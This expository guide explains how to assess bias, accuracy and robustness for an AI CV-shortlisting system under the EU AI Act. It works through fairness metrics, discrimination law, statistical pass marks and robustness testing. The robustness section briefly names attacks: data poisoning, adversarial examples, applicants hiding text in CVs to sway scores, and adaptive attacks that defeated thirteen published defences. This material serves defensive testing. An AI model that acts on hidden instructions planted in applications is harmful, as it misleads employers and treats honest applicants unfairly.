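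Deleting the age field does not safeguard against age bias, since a graduation year reveals a person's approximate age. Chhun and colleagues consider this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", largely obsolete for AI models.

### Three measures of bias

Most measures of bias between groups use the following quantities, which the company calculates separately for each group:

- *p*, the share of the group who are qualified;
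- *s*, the share of the group whom the system selects;
- *m*, the share of qualified people whom the system misses;
- *f*, the share of unqualified people whom it wrongly selects;
- *v*, the share of selected people who are qualified.

| Measure | Requirement for groups 1 and 2 | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | s₁ = s₂ | Demographic parity |
| Equal error rates | m₁ = m₂ and f₁ = f₂ | Equalised odds |
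| Equal reliability of a positive result | v₁ = v₂ | Predictive parity |

Selection rates are the easiest measure to calculate because they don't require knowing which applicants are qualified. A system that picked applicants at random would therefore pass a test comparing selection rates between groups.

The other two measures depend on a judgement of who was qualified, and equal error rates require that judgement for rejected applicants too. A bank, for example, can't observe whether someone it turned down would have repaid the loan. The software company can reuse the recruiters' blind ratings from its label check if the sample includes rejected applicants, but a prejudice the recruiters share wouldn't show up in the error rates.

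### Why the measures conflict

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. Half of the first group is qualified, but only a fifth of the second. In both groups the system misses 20% of the qualified people, and 80% of those it selects are qualified. (It selects far more people than the usual 20 out of 200, which keeps the numbers round.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
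| Unqualified | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 |
| Share of selected people who are qualified (*v*) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of qualified people missed (*m*) | 20% | 20% |
| **Share of unqualified people wrongly selected (*f*)** | **20%** | **5%** |
| Share of the group selected (*s*) | 50% | 20% |

A positive result is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses qualified people equally often. Yet an unqualified person in group 1 is four times as likely to get on the shortlist as one in group 2, and the selection rates differ widely.

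This follows from the arithmetic, whatever the model. In a group of N people, the system selects Np(1 − m) qualified ones. For each of them it also selects (1 − v)/v unqualified ones, by the definition of *v*. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by all N(1 − p) unqualified people gives

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* must differ too. The only useful exception is a system that never selects an unqualified person, and even then the two groups would have different selection rates. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017, in a study of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores at about the same time.

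How much the conflict matters depends on how much the groups differ in their share of qualified people. If 20% of one group and 19% of the other are qualified, the formula gives rates of wrong selection of 5.0% and 4.7%, and a provider that allows a difference of one or two percentage points can satisfy all three measures. If the shares are 50% and 20%, no reasonable tolerance would let the provider satisfy all three.

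### Choosing a measure

Chhun and colleagues show the consequences of each choice using the example of a bank that receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 80 applicants would repay, and in group B, 50 would.

| What the bank makes equal | Applicants approved (A / B) | Good borrowers approved (A / B) | Approved borrowers who repay (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 60% / 60% | 75% / 100% | 100% / 83% |
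| Error rates | 74% / 50% | 90% / 90% | 97% / 90% |
| Reliability | 80% / 40% | 95% / 76% | 95% / 95% |

Under the first policy, the bank rejects a quarter of the good borrowers in group A and lends to ten people in group B who will default. Under the third, loans default at the same rate in both groups, but the bank rejects good borrowers almost five times as often in group B as in group A. Someone can complain of unfairness under every policy, and more data would not settle which complaint deserves priority.

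Chhun and colleagues suggest choosing between reliability and error rates by asking which mistake does more harm. Reliability should come first if giving a benefit to the wrong person is more harmful, and error rates should come first if excluding someone who deserves it is. In the shortlisting system, a recruiter reviews the people selected and can remove an unqualified one in minutes, but a qualified applicant who isn't shortlisted loses the chance of the job. This is a good reason to put the miss rate *m* first.

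The company could then require that the miss rate for applicants over 55 exceed the rate for younger ones by at most 5 percentage points, at the upper 95% confidence limit. That is harder to pass than it looks, because the difference carries the sampling error of both groups:

upper limit = (m₁ − m₂) + 1.645 × √(m₁(1 − m₁)/n₁ + m₂(1 − m₂)/n₂).

With 400 qualified people tested in each group and miss rates of 20% and 17%, the measured difference is 3 percentage points but the upper limit is 7.5, so the system fails. To pass with the same rates, the company would need to test more than 2,000 qualified people in each group.

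Chhun and colleagues also recommend training the model several times from different random starting points and repeating the comparison each time, since the gap can change from run to run. They advise checking combinations of characteristics as well. A model can treat men and women alike overall while putting women under 25 at a serious disadvantage.

If the system fails the bias check, the company can rebalance the data, penalize unequal results during training, or adjust the final decisions. Correcting a disparity by sex can worsen one by age, so the company needs to retest every group afterwards. The technical file should also contain the results on the two measures the company did not choose. Management should choose the measure, because that choice determines which applicants are affected by the system's mistakes.

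### What discrimination law adds

The AI Act leaves the definition of discrimination to other EU laws. In the student thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) concludes that the Act regulates bias as a technical matter, while existing equality rules still govern the legal assessment of discrimination. A system could therefore meet the company's own limit for bias and still discriminate unlawfully.

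Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as age or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without an objective and proportionate justification. For example, if the system rewards unbroken careers, it may disadvantage women who took parental leave, and the employer would have to show why the job requires an unbroken career.

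None of the three measures captures either definition. Unequal selection rates can be evidence of a disadvantage, but they don't show whether it is justified. Unequal miss rates are probably harder to justify, because the people missed were qualified. The company could even out the results by adding five points to the score of every applicant over 55, but this would treat younger applicants less favourably because of their age, which may itself be direct discrimination.

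The 2011 *Test-Achats* judgment of the EU's Court of Justice led to a ban on insurance prices that depend on the customer's sex, even where statistics support the difference. Chhun and colleagues read the judgment as a limit on what insurers may put into a pricing model, so average prices for men and women may still differ because of other factors, such as the type of car. They conclude that French and EU law do not appear to require equal selection rates in finance. Their analysis does not cover hiring, which has its own equality directives and case law.

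### Why the four-fifths rule is not a European pass mark

The best-known numerical limit on bias comes from US guidelines on employee selection. Under the **four-fifths rule**, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the shortlisting system selects 10% of younger applicants and 7% of older ones, the ratio is 70%, which is below the limit.

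The rule has no legal force in the EU. Even in the US it was never a full test of legality, since it only indicates when the agencies will normally see evidence of a problem. It rests on the doctrine of "disparate impact", which holds that neutral practices can discriminate through their effects. That doctrine is losing official support in the US. After an executive order in April 2025, agencies including a federal bank regulator announced that they would stop referring to it.

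Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for treating a 20% difference as the boundary between fair and unfair, and note that the rule works badly when selection rates are very high or very low. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 77% of another, the ratio is 81%, just above the 80% threshold, so the bank passes even though it refuses the second group more than four times as often. When selection rates are low, choosing 10 out of 100 people from one group and 7 out of 100 from another fails, although chance could easily explain the difference.

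The rule also compares only selection rates. The system in the two-group example had equal miss rates and equally reliable results, but its ratio of selection rates was 20/50, or 40%. The company can use the 80% figure as a prompt to investigate, but it needs another justification for its pass mark. Regulators face the same difficulty. Equinet's guide for national equality bodies, *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), lists ambiguity in thresholds among the open challenges.

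### When a provider may use sensitive data to find bias

A company can't compare results by ethnicity without some information about ethnicity. EU data protection law normally prohibits using "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so the software company can test for bias by age or sex under the ordinary data protection rules.

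For the special categories, Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception. The 2026 amending regulation inserted it in place of Article 10(5), which had given providers of high-risk systems a similar permission. A provider may use such data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct the biases covered by points (f) and (g), and must meet six conditions on top of data protection law:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
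2. The provider limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and similar details with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
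6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition means the company has to try less intrusive tests before it uses sensitive data. It could score the same CV under names common in different ethnic groups. If the score changed, the company would have found one kind of bias without using sensitive data about real applicants. But the test would miss bias that works through schools or addresses, and the company could give that as its reason for needing sensitive data.

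Under the fifth condition, the company can't keep the data for as long as it keeps the technical file. It should keep the group totals and error rates instead, and expect to collect new data for any later test.

Article 4a(2) extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It does not require them to look for bias. The extension could matter for the shortlisting system. Read literally, the fourth condition would prevent an employer that held data on applicants' disabilities for such a test from passing the data to the software company, but the employer can now run the comparison itself and send back only the totals.

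The European Union reasons in the amending regulation's preamble that harmful bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, or from systems outside the high-risk category, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. It also says the permission should be available early enough for providers to prepare for the high-risk requirements.

Nine digital-rights and civil society groups objected to the exception in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper led by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi). They fear it will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also consider pseudonymisation inadequate, since AI tools can re-identify people from detailed records. Finally, they warn of weak oversight for systems that are not high-risk, because most of the Act's requirements do not apply to them.

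The point about pseudonymisation is convincing for job applications, because a list of employers and dates often identifies a person without a name. But it supports strict enforcement of the access and deletion conditions more than it supports a ban, which would make some biases impossible to measure. The worry about oversight is harder to answer, because although data protection authorities can still inspect the provider of an ordinary office tool, that provider has no high-risk technical file in which to justify its bias tests.

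### What the draft European standard contains

CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard on bias, prEN 18283. According to DIN's project page, the draft is dated November 2026 and defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in data and bias from design choices such as the algorithm.

The public summary doesn't name a measure of bias or indicate that the standard specifies one. It refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which suggests that the companies will keep much of the choice. An outline that Davenport presented in June 2025 had a heading for measures of bias, with the note "help welcomed". An earlier technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24027:2023* (2023), presents several measures side by side.

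DIN's publisher already sells the draft, so the software company can check whether it narrows the options. Every European standard goes through a public enquiry before adoption, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and employers, unions and applicants' groups can use the enquiry to argue for a particular measure. Meanwhile, the company has to write down which differences between groups it considers unwanted, and that document matters more when a draft relies on the provider's specification.

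## Choosing an accuracy measure and a pass mark

Article 15 covers how well the system works overall, which a check for bias between groups does not measure. A system that misses half the qualified applicants in every age group would pass a check for bias between those groups and still perform poorly. The article's first paragraph requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", the second tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks, and the third requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use.

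The Act doesn't define accuracy. Engineers normally use the word to mean the share of predictions that are correct, but the Commission meant something broader. Its request to CEN and CENELEC for standards, as quoted in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, describes accuracy as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" that its designers intended, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reaches the same reading from the Act's definition of performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The purpose of the shortlisting system is to put the qualified applicants in front of a recruiter who doesn't have time to read all 200 applications, so its accuracy measure should reflect how well it does that.

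### What the Commission has done about benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared test for comparing systems on the same tasks. The Commission only has to encourage benchmarks "as appropriate". According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, it was uncertain in April 2026 whether anyone was developing them. No Commission-backed benchmark for hiring appears to have come out since.

EURAMET (2025), the association of Europe's national measurement institutes, invited proposals for a project on measuring AI performance for certification, citing the AI Act as one reason. According to EURAMET, the EU co-funded programme behind the project has an expected budget of around €690 million for all of metrology, the science of measurement. EURAMET also scheduled an online workshop on commonly agreed metrics for AI for autumn 2026, to inform a research call in 2027. Projects from that call are very unlikely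 to produce a benchmark before the duties start to apply in December 2027.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has concentrated on why benchmarks mislead. Its *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review of about 110 studies, which found that many benchmarks fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Other work for the EU, such as the study of safety benchmarks by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), concerns general-purpose models. For now, the software company has to build its own test.

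### Why 90% accuracy can be worthless

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are qualified. A system that rejects everyone is 90% accurate, because it is right about the 900 unqualified people, but it finds none of the qualified ones. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* gives a real example of the same problem, a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

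Two other measures separate the useful systems from the useless ones:

- **recall** is the share of qualified people whom the system finds, so it equals 1 minus the miss rate;
- **precision** is the share of people on the shortlist who are qualified.

| What the system does | Shortlisted | Qualified people found | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% | Undefined |
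| Accepts everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Picks 20 per vacancy at random | 100 | 10 | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| Picks the 20 highest scores per vacancy | 100 | 70 | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Picks the 40 highest scores per vacancy | 200 | 90 | 88% | 90% | 45% |

The last two rows show the same model with a shorter and a longer list. The longer list has lower accuracy than rejecting everyone, although it finds 90 of the 100 qualified people. Recall alone is no better, because a provider can reach 100% by accepting every applicant. A recall requirement therefore also needs a minimum precision or a maximum list length.

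Many teams prefer a single score. The most common one is the F-score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

The developer chooses β, and a higher value gives recall more weight. With β at 1, the shorter list scores 0.70 and the longer one 0.60. Raising β to 2 leaves the shorter list at 0.70 but lifts the longer one to 0.75. The choice of β therefore decides whether 20 more qualified people reach a recruiter. Readers can't see this from the final score alone, so the company should report recall and precision separately.

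Another popular score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen qualified applicant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unqualified one. Even a value as high as 95% means that, in a vacancy with 180 unqualified applicants, on average nine of them rank above a qualified one, which is a lot on a list of 20.

### Which choices decide who bears the errors

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* examines four choices that shape any accuracy figure and argues that each involves both technical and value judgements. That is right, but the balance varies from choice to choice, and it helps to separate the two kinds of judgement.

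| Choice | What an engineer can settle | What decides who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | How to calculate recall and precision | Whether a missed applicant matters more than a recruiter's wasted time |
| Balance between measures | Whether the formula does what its designers intended | The weight of each measure |
| Test data and uncertainty | Whether the test is independent of the training, and how wide the margin of error is | Which groups get enough cases for a reliable figure of their own |
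| Acceptable level | Whether the result meets the limit | What to compare the system with, and how many errors to tolerate |

Some decisions about test data are right or wrong regardless of anyone's values. In skin cancer data, one patient may have several photographs, and if some are in the training data and others in the test data, the result may be a poor guide to accuracy on new patients. The company has the same problem with people who apply for several jobs, so it should put all of one person's applications in either the training data or the test data.

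Whoever decides which characteristics to balance in the test also decides which groups get a reliable figure. Matching every combination of characteristics takes a very large data set, so a common compromise is to match the share of each characteristic separately and leave the combinations uncontrolled. The figure for older women with foreign diplomas may then be unreliable even though the figures for women, for older people and for people with foreign diplomas all look sound.

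The engineers can make and document the decisions in the middle column. Management should make those in the right-hand column, preferably after talking to people who represent applicants.

### Four ways to set the pass mark

The company could require its system to do at least as well as the recruiters whose reading it replaces, so that applicants are no worse off on average than before. It can measure this baseline by giving recruiters the test applications under their normal time pressure and counting how many qualified people they find. These can't be the same recruiters whose ratings define "qualified", because they would be scored against their own judgments. The company still has to choose whether the system should match the average recruiter or the best one. The pass mark also depends on the system's role. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* gives the example of a skin cancer system,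 which has to outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups but may not need to be as accurate if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

A system that matches the human baseline can still do more harm than people would, because copies of one system make the same mistakes, whereas people's mistakes differ. Suppose recruiters and the system both miss 30% of qualified people, and a qualified person applies to five employers. If five recruiters err independently, the chance that all of them miss this person is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five employers use the system and it misreads the CV in the same way every time, the chance is 30%. Real cases will fall in between.

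A second method is to match the best system available. The law gives this some support, since the European Commission's *Recital 74* page ties the appropriate level to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", though that phrase suggests established practice more than the single best product. If a competitor's system finds 95% of qualified applicants, an applicant can fairly ask why this one finds only 85%. But competitors test on their own data and choose their own measures, so their figures are rarely comparable. Matching the best system would also be a weak justification if every hiring system on the market missed 40% of qualified people.

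Limiting expected harm fits the Act's own definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The company counts each type of error and weights it. Let a missed qualified applicant count U times as much as an unqualified one on the shortlist. For the 1,000 applicants above, the shorter list misses 30 people and wrongly includes 30, and the longer one misses 10 and wrongly includes 110:

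- harm with 20 per vacancy = 30U + 30;
- harm with 40 per vacancy = 10U + 110.

The longer list does less harm whenever U is above 4. The method's main advantage is that people who would never agree on an exact value for U may well agree that losing the chance of a job is more than four times as bad as losing a few minutes of a recruiter's time.

The objection to U is that it puts different people's losses on one scale. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* treats even the assumption that a valid U exists as a value judgement, which is ethically controversial when the losses are a patient's death and a health service's reduced efficiency. In hiring, the wasted minutes are the employer's loss and the miss is the applicant's, but only the employer is the software company's customer. The formula also doesn't show whether either of the two systems it compares is good enough, so somebody has to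 set a maximum.

Finally, a sector may already have an accuracy limit. For example, EU law sets accuracy requirements for 14 categories of measuring instruments, including electricity meters and scales (Thiel, 2025, *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*). A limit like this has a legitimacy that a company's own figure cannot have, and testers already know how to apply it.

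Few high-risk uses already have a limit, though, and an old limit may not cover what the AI does. Thiel mentions that German smart-meter systems have begun to log possible measurement failures for a person to judge. A limit on meter-reading errors would not govern how many failures the logging function may miss. For robustness, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) proposes combining general standards with sector-specific provisions and a shared repository of benchmarks. A similar arrangement for accuracy could eventually give hiring its own limit.

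Until then, expected harm is the best starting point for the shortlisting system, with the human baseline as a minimum. Suppose management decides that the system may miss at most one qualified applicant in ten when it shortlists no more than 40 out of 200, after checking that recruiters do no better under normal conditions. The pass mark is then a recall of 90%.

### When the result is close to the limit

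The longer list in the example found 90 of 100 qualified people. Its true recall could be lower than 90%, because with so few cases the lower one-sided 95% confidence limit is only about 85%. The company therefore needs a rule for applying the pass mark that accounts for the test's uncertainty. The table applies three obvious rules to a test with 400 qualified applicants and gives approximate probabilities.

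| Rule for passing | Qualified people the system must find, out of 400 | Chance that a system with a true recall of 88% passes | Chance that a system with a true recall of 92% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower confidence limit is at least 90% | 369 | Under 1% | 53% |
| The measured recall is at least 90% | 360 | 12% | 6% |
| The upper confidence limit is at least 90% | 350 | 66% | Under 1% |

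Under the strictest rule, uncertainty counts against the provider, which has to hold back an adequate system more than half of the time. The most lenient rule shifts the risk to applicants, because a system that is too weak usually passes. Using the measured value alone is less neutral than it looks, since a system right at the limit passes by chance about half the time.

Article 9(8) requires "probabilistic thresholds" without specifying which of these rules to use. The case for the strict rule is stronger because the provider can reduce the uncertainty by running a larger test, while applicants can't reduce it. With 1,600 qualified applicants in the test instead of 400, a system with a true recall of 92% would pass the strict rule about nine times in ten. The lenient rule rewards smaller tests, because they are harder to fail. The strict rule is especially hard on small providers and on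 rare occupations, where 1,600 qualified applicants may not exist, so some providers may have to narrow the system's intended purpose.

These figures don't account for similarities between applicants for the same vacancy. With the earlier correction for these similarities, 400 people from 40 vacancies count as about 276, and the system has to find 371 of the 400 instead of 369. Another common method is bootstrapping, in which a program draws many alternative test sets from the same data and records how much the result varies. Here the program should draw whole vacancies, not individual applicants, or it will understate the uncertainty.

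### What to declare in the instructions

Article 15(3) requires that customers be told the result. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, reduces this to a yes-or-no check of whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are documented, which a system with a recall of 40% could pass. Under the recital, the information should also be clear and free of "misleading statements". "94% accurate" would be true of the shorter list in the example but would mislead almost any employer, because the list leaves out 30 of the 100 qualified people.

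A better declaration for a system that passed might read: "In a test on 40 vacancies, the system shortlisted 40 of the 200 applicants for each vacancy. It shortlisted 372 of the 400 qualified applicants (93%). The true figure is probably at least 90%. Slightly under a quarter of the shortlisted applicants were qualified."

Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. Robustness testing deals with changed conditions of use, but the length of the list also limits the share of qualified applicants it can include. If 60 of the 200 applicants for a vacancy are qualified, a list of 40 can contain at most two-thirds of them, however good the model is. The employer needs to know this before choosing the length of the list.

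## Specifying and testing robustness

The software company's declared accuracy figure comes from applications that reached the model without problems. In use, some CVs arrive as crooked scans, file converters crash, and a few applicants try to trick the system. Article 15(4) and (5) require the system to cope with such problems. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the two paragraphs cover four kinds of problem.

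| Source of trouble | Duty | Example from the shortlisting system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and faults inside the system | Be "as resilient as possible" | The file converter returns an empty page, and the model scores it |
| Errors and inconsistencies in the surroundings, including people and other systems | The same | An employer's recruitment software starts exporting dates in another format |
| Feedback loops, if the system keeps learning after sale | Eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and mitigate any loops | The model learns from invitations that its own shortlists influenced |
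| Attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | Be "resilient" | An applicant hides text in a CV to influence the score |

Article 15(5) also lists the weaknesses specific to AI. Attackers can tamper with the training data or a pre-trained component (poisoning), or craft inputs that make the model err (adversarial examples). They can also try to extract confidential information or exploit other flaws in the model.

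### Accident or attack

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act separates them. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), robustness under Article 15(4) concerns unintentional disruptions, and cybersecurity under Article 15(5) concerns deliberate ones.

Some sources use the words differently. In its discussion of Article 15, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) applies "robustness" to systems that keep working as intended while someone tries to bypass their safeguards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard, also counts resistance to adversarial examples as robustness. Nolte and colleagues' reading fits the Act's text better, because adversarial examples appear only in the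 paragraph on attacks.

Accidents and attacks call for different tests. Accidents happen with some frequency, so a provider can sample them and count failures. An attacker searches for an input that works and then uses it every time, so a low average failure rate is poor protection against attacks.

Some cases are hard to classify. An applicant is allowed to upload a CV but not to manipulate the scoring, so hidden text in the CV probably falls under Article 15(5). A recruiter who edits a friend's application is an authorised user rather than a third party, so the company can treat that as foreseeable misuse in its risk management under Article 9.

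Nolte and colleagues also contrast "as resilient as possible" in one paragraph with "resilient" in the other. The longer phrase creates the same difficulty as "to the best extent possible" did for data errors, and a company can resolve it the same way, by recording the measures it considered and rejected.

They also point out that the Act regulates systems, whereas much of the research concerns models. The difference matters for CVs because a file converter can scramble the text of a two-column layout before it reaches the model, and a test of the model alone would miss the problem.

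### Six steps to a robustness criterion

*Lost in Vagueness* divides a robustness requirement into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and which changes it has to withstand. The answers can vary widely, even between two medical image classifiers that use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease. Researchers tested one, which finds kidney cancer in tissue slides, against six kinds of deliberate attack at three strengths. Researchers trained the other, which finds signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Either test would have been of little use for assessing the other system's main risk.

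A provider can work through the requirement like this:

1. State the conditions of use: file types, languages, kinds of vacancy and the usual number of applicants.
2. List the changes the system must withstand, using support tickets, recruiters' experience and past failures.
3. Fix the size of each change, so that two testers would produce similar test files.
4. Choose the measure and its limit.
5. Run the test on the whole system, with each change alone and then in realistic combinations, such as a two-column CV that someone has also scanned.
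6. Define what the system must do outside its conditions of use, and test that too.

For the shortlisting system, the result might look like this. The limits are invented, and each applies to the upper 95% confidence limit.

| Change | Size | What counts as a failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Two columns, same words | A shortlisted applicant loses their place | 2% |
| Poor scan | 150 dots per inch, tilted by up to 3 degrees | The same | 4% |
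| Typing errors | One per 100 words, none in the name of a licence | The same | 2% |
| Wording | Same facts, rewritten by a person | The same | 3% |
| Missing licence | The tester deletes a licence that the job requires | The score does not fall | 5% |
| Unsupported language | The whole CV | The system gives a score instead of passing the CV to a recruiter | 1% |

The row on licences is there because stability alone is easy to achieve. A system that gave everyone a score of 50 would give the same scores whatever the layout. A useful system's scores have to change when relevant details change and stay the same when irrelevant ones do, so it needs tests of both.

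Many tests get the **size** of the change wrong. A non-binding robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) uses the example of a system that detects false complaints. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, replaces a random 5% of the words in each, and checks how the classification reacts. This test is easy to reproduce, but replacing random words can change a complaint's meaning. If "never" disappears, for example, a different classification may be correct. For the CVs, the company should have a second person confirm that a sample of the altered files still contains the same facts.

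The **measure** can also hide failures. ISO/IEC's draft describes two main approaches. A tester can measure performance with and without the change and report the drop, or count the individual cases in which the system reacts wrongly. Suppose a new layout pushes 30 qualified people off the shortlist and brings on 30 other qualified people. Recall stays the same, so the first approach shows no drop, but 30 people have lost their place because of formatting. Counting cases is fairer to individuals here. It also takes less work, because the tester only compares two outputs and does not have to judge who was qualified.

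### What to do outside the conditions of use

ISO/IEC's draft separates unusual inputs within the system's intended domain from inputs outside it. Its example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and rare words are part of the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing on Austrian speech doesn't mean the product supports it, but it shows users how the product will perform if they use it that way.

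The Act's recital 75, which AESIA quotes, mentions mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" outside predetermined boundaries. Stopping is often safe for a machine, but if a hiring system stops processing an application, the application may be lost. The safe behaviour is to pass it to a recruiter with a visible reason and no score. A score of zero would be the worst outcome because it looks like a judgement of the application.

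This takes two measures. Suppose the company submits 500 CVs in unsupported languages and the system correctly passes 498 to a recruiter. The measured failure rate is 0.4%, but an exact calculation puts the upper bound at about 1.3%, so the system fails the 1% limit in the table. The company also has to count false alarms. If the system wrongly passes on 2% of ordinary CVs, a recruiter has four extra applications to read for every 200. At 20%, the recruiter would have 40, and employers would probably switch the feature off.

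### Two thousand reformatted applications

The layout criterion uses 2,000 shortlisted applications and sets a limit of 2% on the upper 95% confidence limit. Suppose that 30 applicants lose their place. The measured share p is 30/2,000, or 1.5%, and its standard error is

√(0.015 × 0.985/2,000) ≈ 0.27%.

A standard 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so its upper end is 1.5% + 1.96 × 0.272% ≈ 2.03%, just above the limit. But the one-sided formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and gives 1.95%, just below the limit.

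| Applicants who lose their place | Measured share | Upper limit, one-sided formula | Upper end of the two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1.3% | 1.72% | 1.80% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 1.95% | 2.03% |
| 58 | 2.9% | 3.52% | 3.64% |

So whether the system passes depends on the choice of formula, which many test plans don't specify. Both formulas are approximations, and an exact calculation shows that the system fails. If the true failure rate were 2%, a sample of 2,000 would contain 30 or fewer failures about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% that a one-sided 95% limit allows. With 29 failures, the system would have passed. The company should write the exact method into the criterion before the test, or someone will be tempted to choose the formula afterwards.

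With 58 failures, the system clearly misses the requirement, because even the lower end of the two-sided interval, 2.9% − 0.74% ≈ 2.2%, is above the limit.

A system with a true failure rate of 1.5% would fail this test about half the time, because 2,000 applications are too few to distinguish 1.5% from 2% reliably. With 8,000 applications, it would pass about 19 times in 20, but the company has to choose the larger sample in advance, as in a label audit.

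The choice of applicants matters as much as their number. If the company had drawn 2,000 from everyone who applied, only about 200 would have been on a shortlist. If 15 of those 200 lost their place and 15 other applicants gained one, the company could report that 1.5% of decisions changed (30 in 2,000), even though 7.5% of the shortlisted applicants (15 in 200) had lost their place.

The company can run the test in reverse to check the separate criterion for people whom the system left off because of their CV's layout. It takes rejected CVs that already have two columns, converts them to a plain layout and counts how many gain a place. The limit for this test should be at least as strict as for the original test.

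### Faults and feedback loops

Under Article 15(4), technical redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans, is one possible way to achieve robustness. The way to find out whether a backup works is to make part of the system fail. Buscemi and colleagues list three relevant methods: stress testing under extreme loads or unusual cases, detecting shifts in the data, and deliberately injecting faults in an environment that resembles the real one.

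The company could cut the connection to the converter halfway through a file, fill the disk, or deliver the same application twice. It should count silent failures, in which the system scores an application although part of it is missing. If 300 varied faults produce no silent failures, the true rate for faults of those kinds is probably below 1%, by the 3/n rule, but the test doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody thought of.

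Feedback loops need a longer test because the damage builds up slowly. The Act applies its feedback-loop duty to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. AESIA's guide includes both systems that learn automatically and those that receive planned updates from newly collected data. On that reading, quarterly retraining on recent invitations would count.

Suppose that the system shortlists 9% of applicants over 55 and 12% of younger ones, a ratio of 75%, and that each retraining lowers the ratio by a tenth. After five rounds it is

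75% × 0.9⁵ ≈ 44%.

No single round looks alarming, so a company that compares each version only with the one before it could approve all five. It should also compare every version with the original.

Before release, the company can simulate the loop on past vacancies. It trains a model on the oldest ones, uses it to shortlist applicants for the next batch, keeps positive labels only for people on those shortlists, and retrains. After five rounds, it compares the looped model with one trained on recruiters' blind readings of every application. A reasonable criterion is that the share of qualified people the looped model misses is at most 3 percentage points higher, overall and in each age group. For networks that learn continuously, ISO/IEC's draft also requires testers to assess the updated network on both the earlier and the new data.

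### Sampling, searching and proving

All the tests so far use samples to estimate how often the system fails if changes occur in roughly the proportions the tester chose. These estimates are suitable for accidental changes, but they provide little information about the worst case. Suppose ten common layouts each cause 1.5% of shortlisted applicants to lose their place. If every layout affects different people, 15% of shortlisted applicants are vulnerable to at least one layout.

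A **worst-case search** looks for those weak spots. For each application, a program tries many permitted changes and keeps the one that does the most damage. It can try every option if there are only ten layouts, but images and free text allow too many changes, so it uses the model's responses to guide the search. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search method was too weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, most of which had encouraging test results, and got round all of them with attacks adapted to each.

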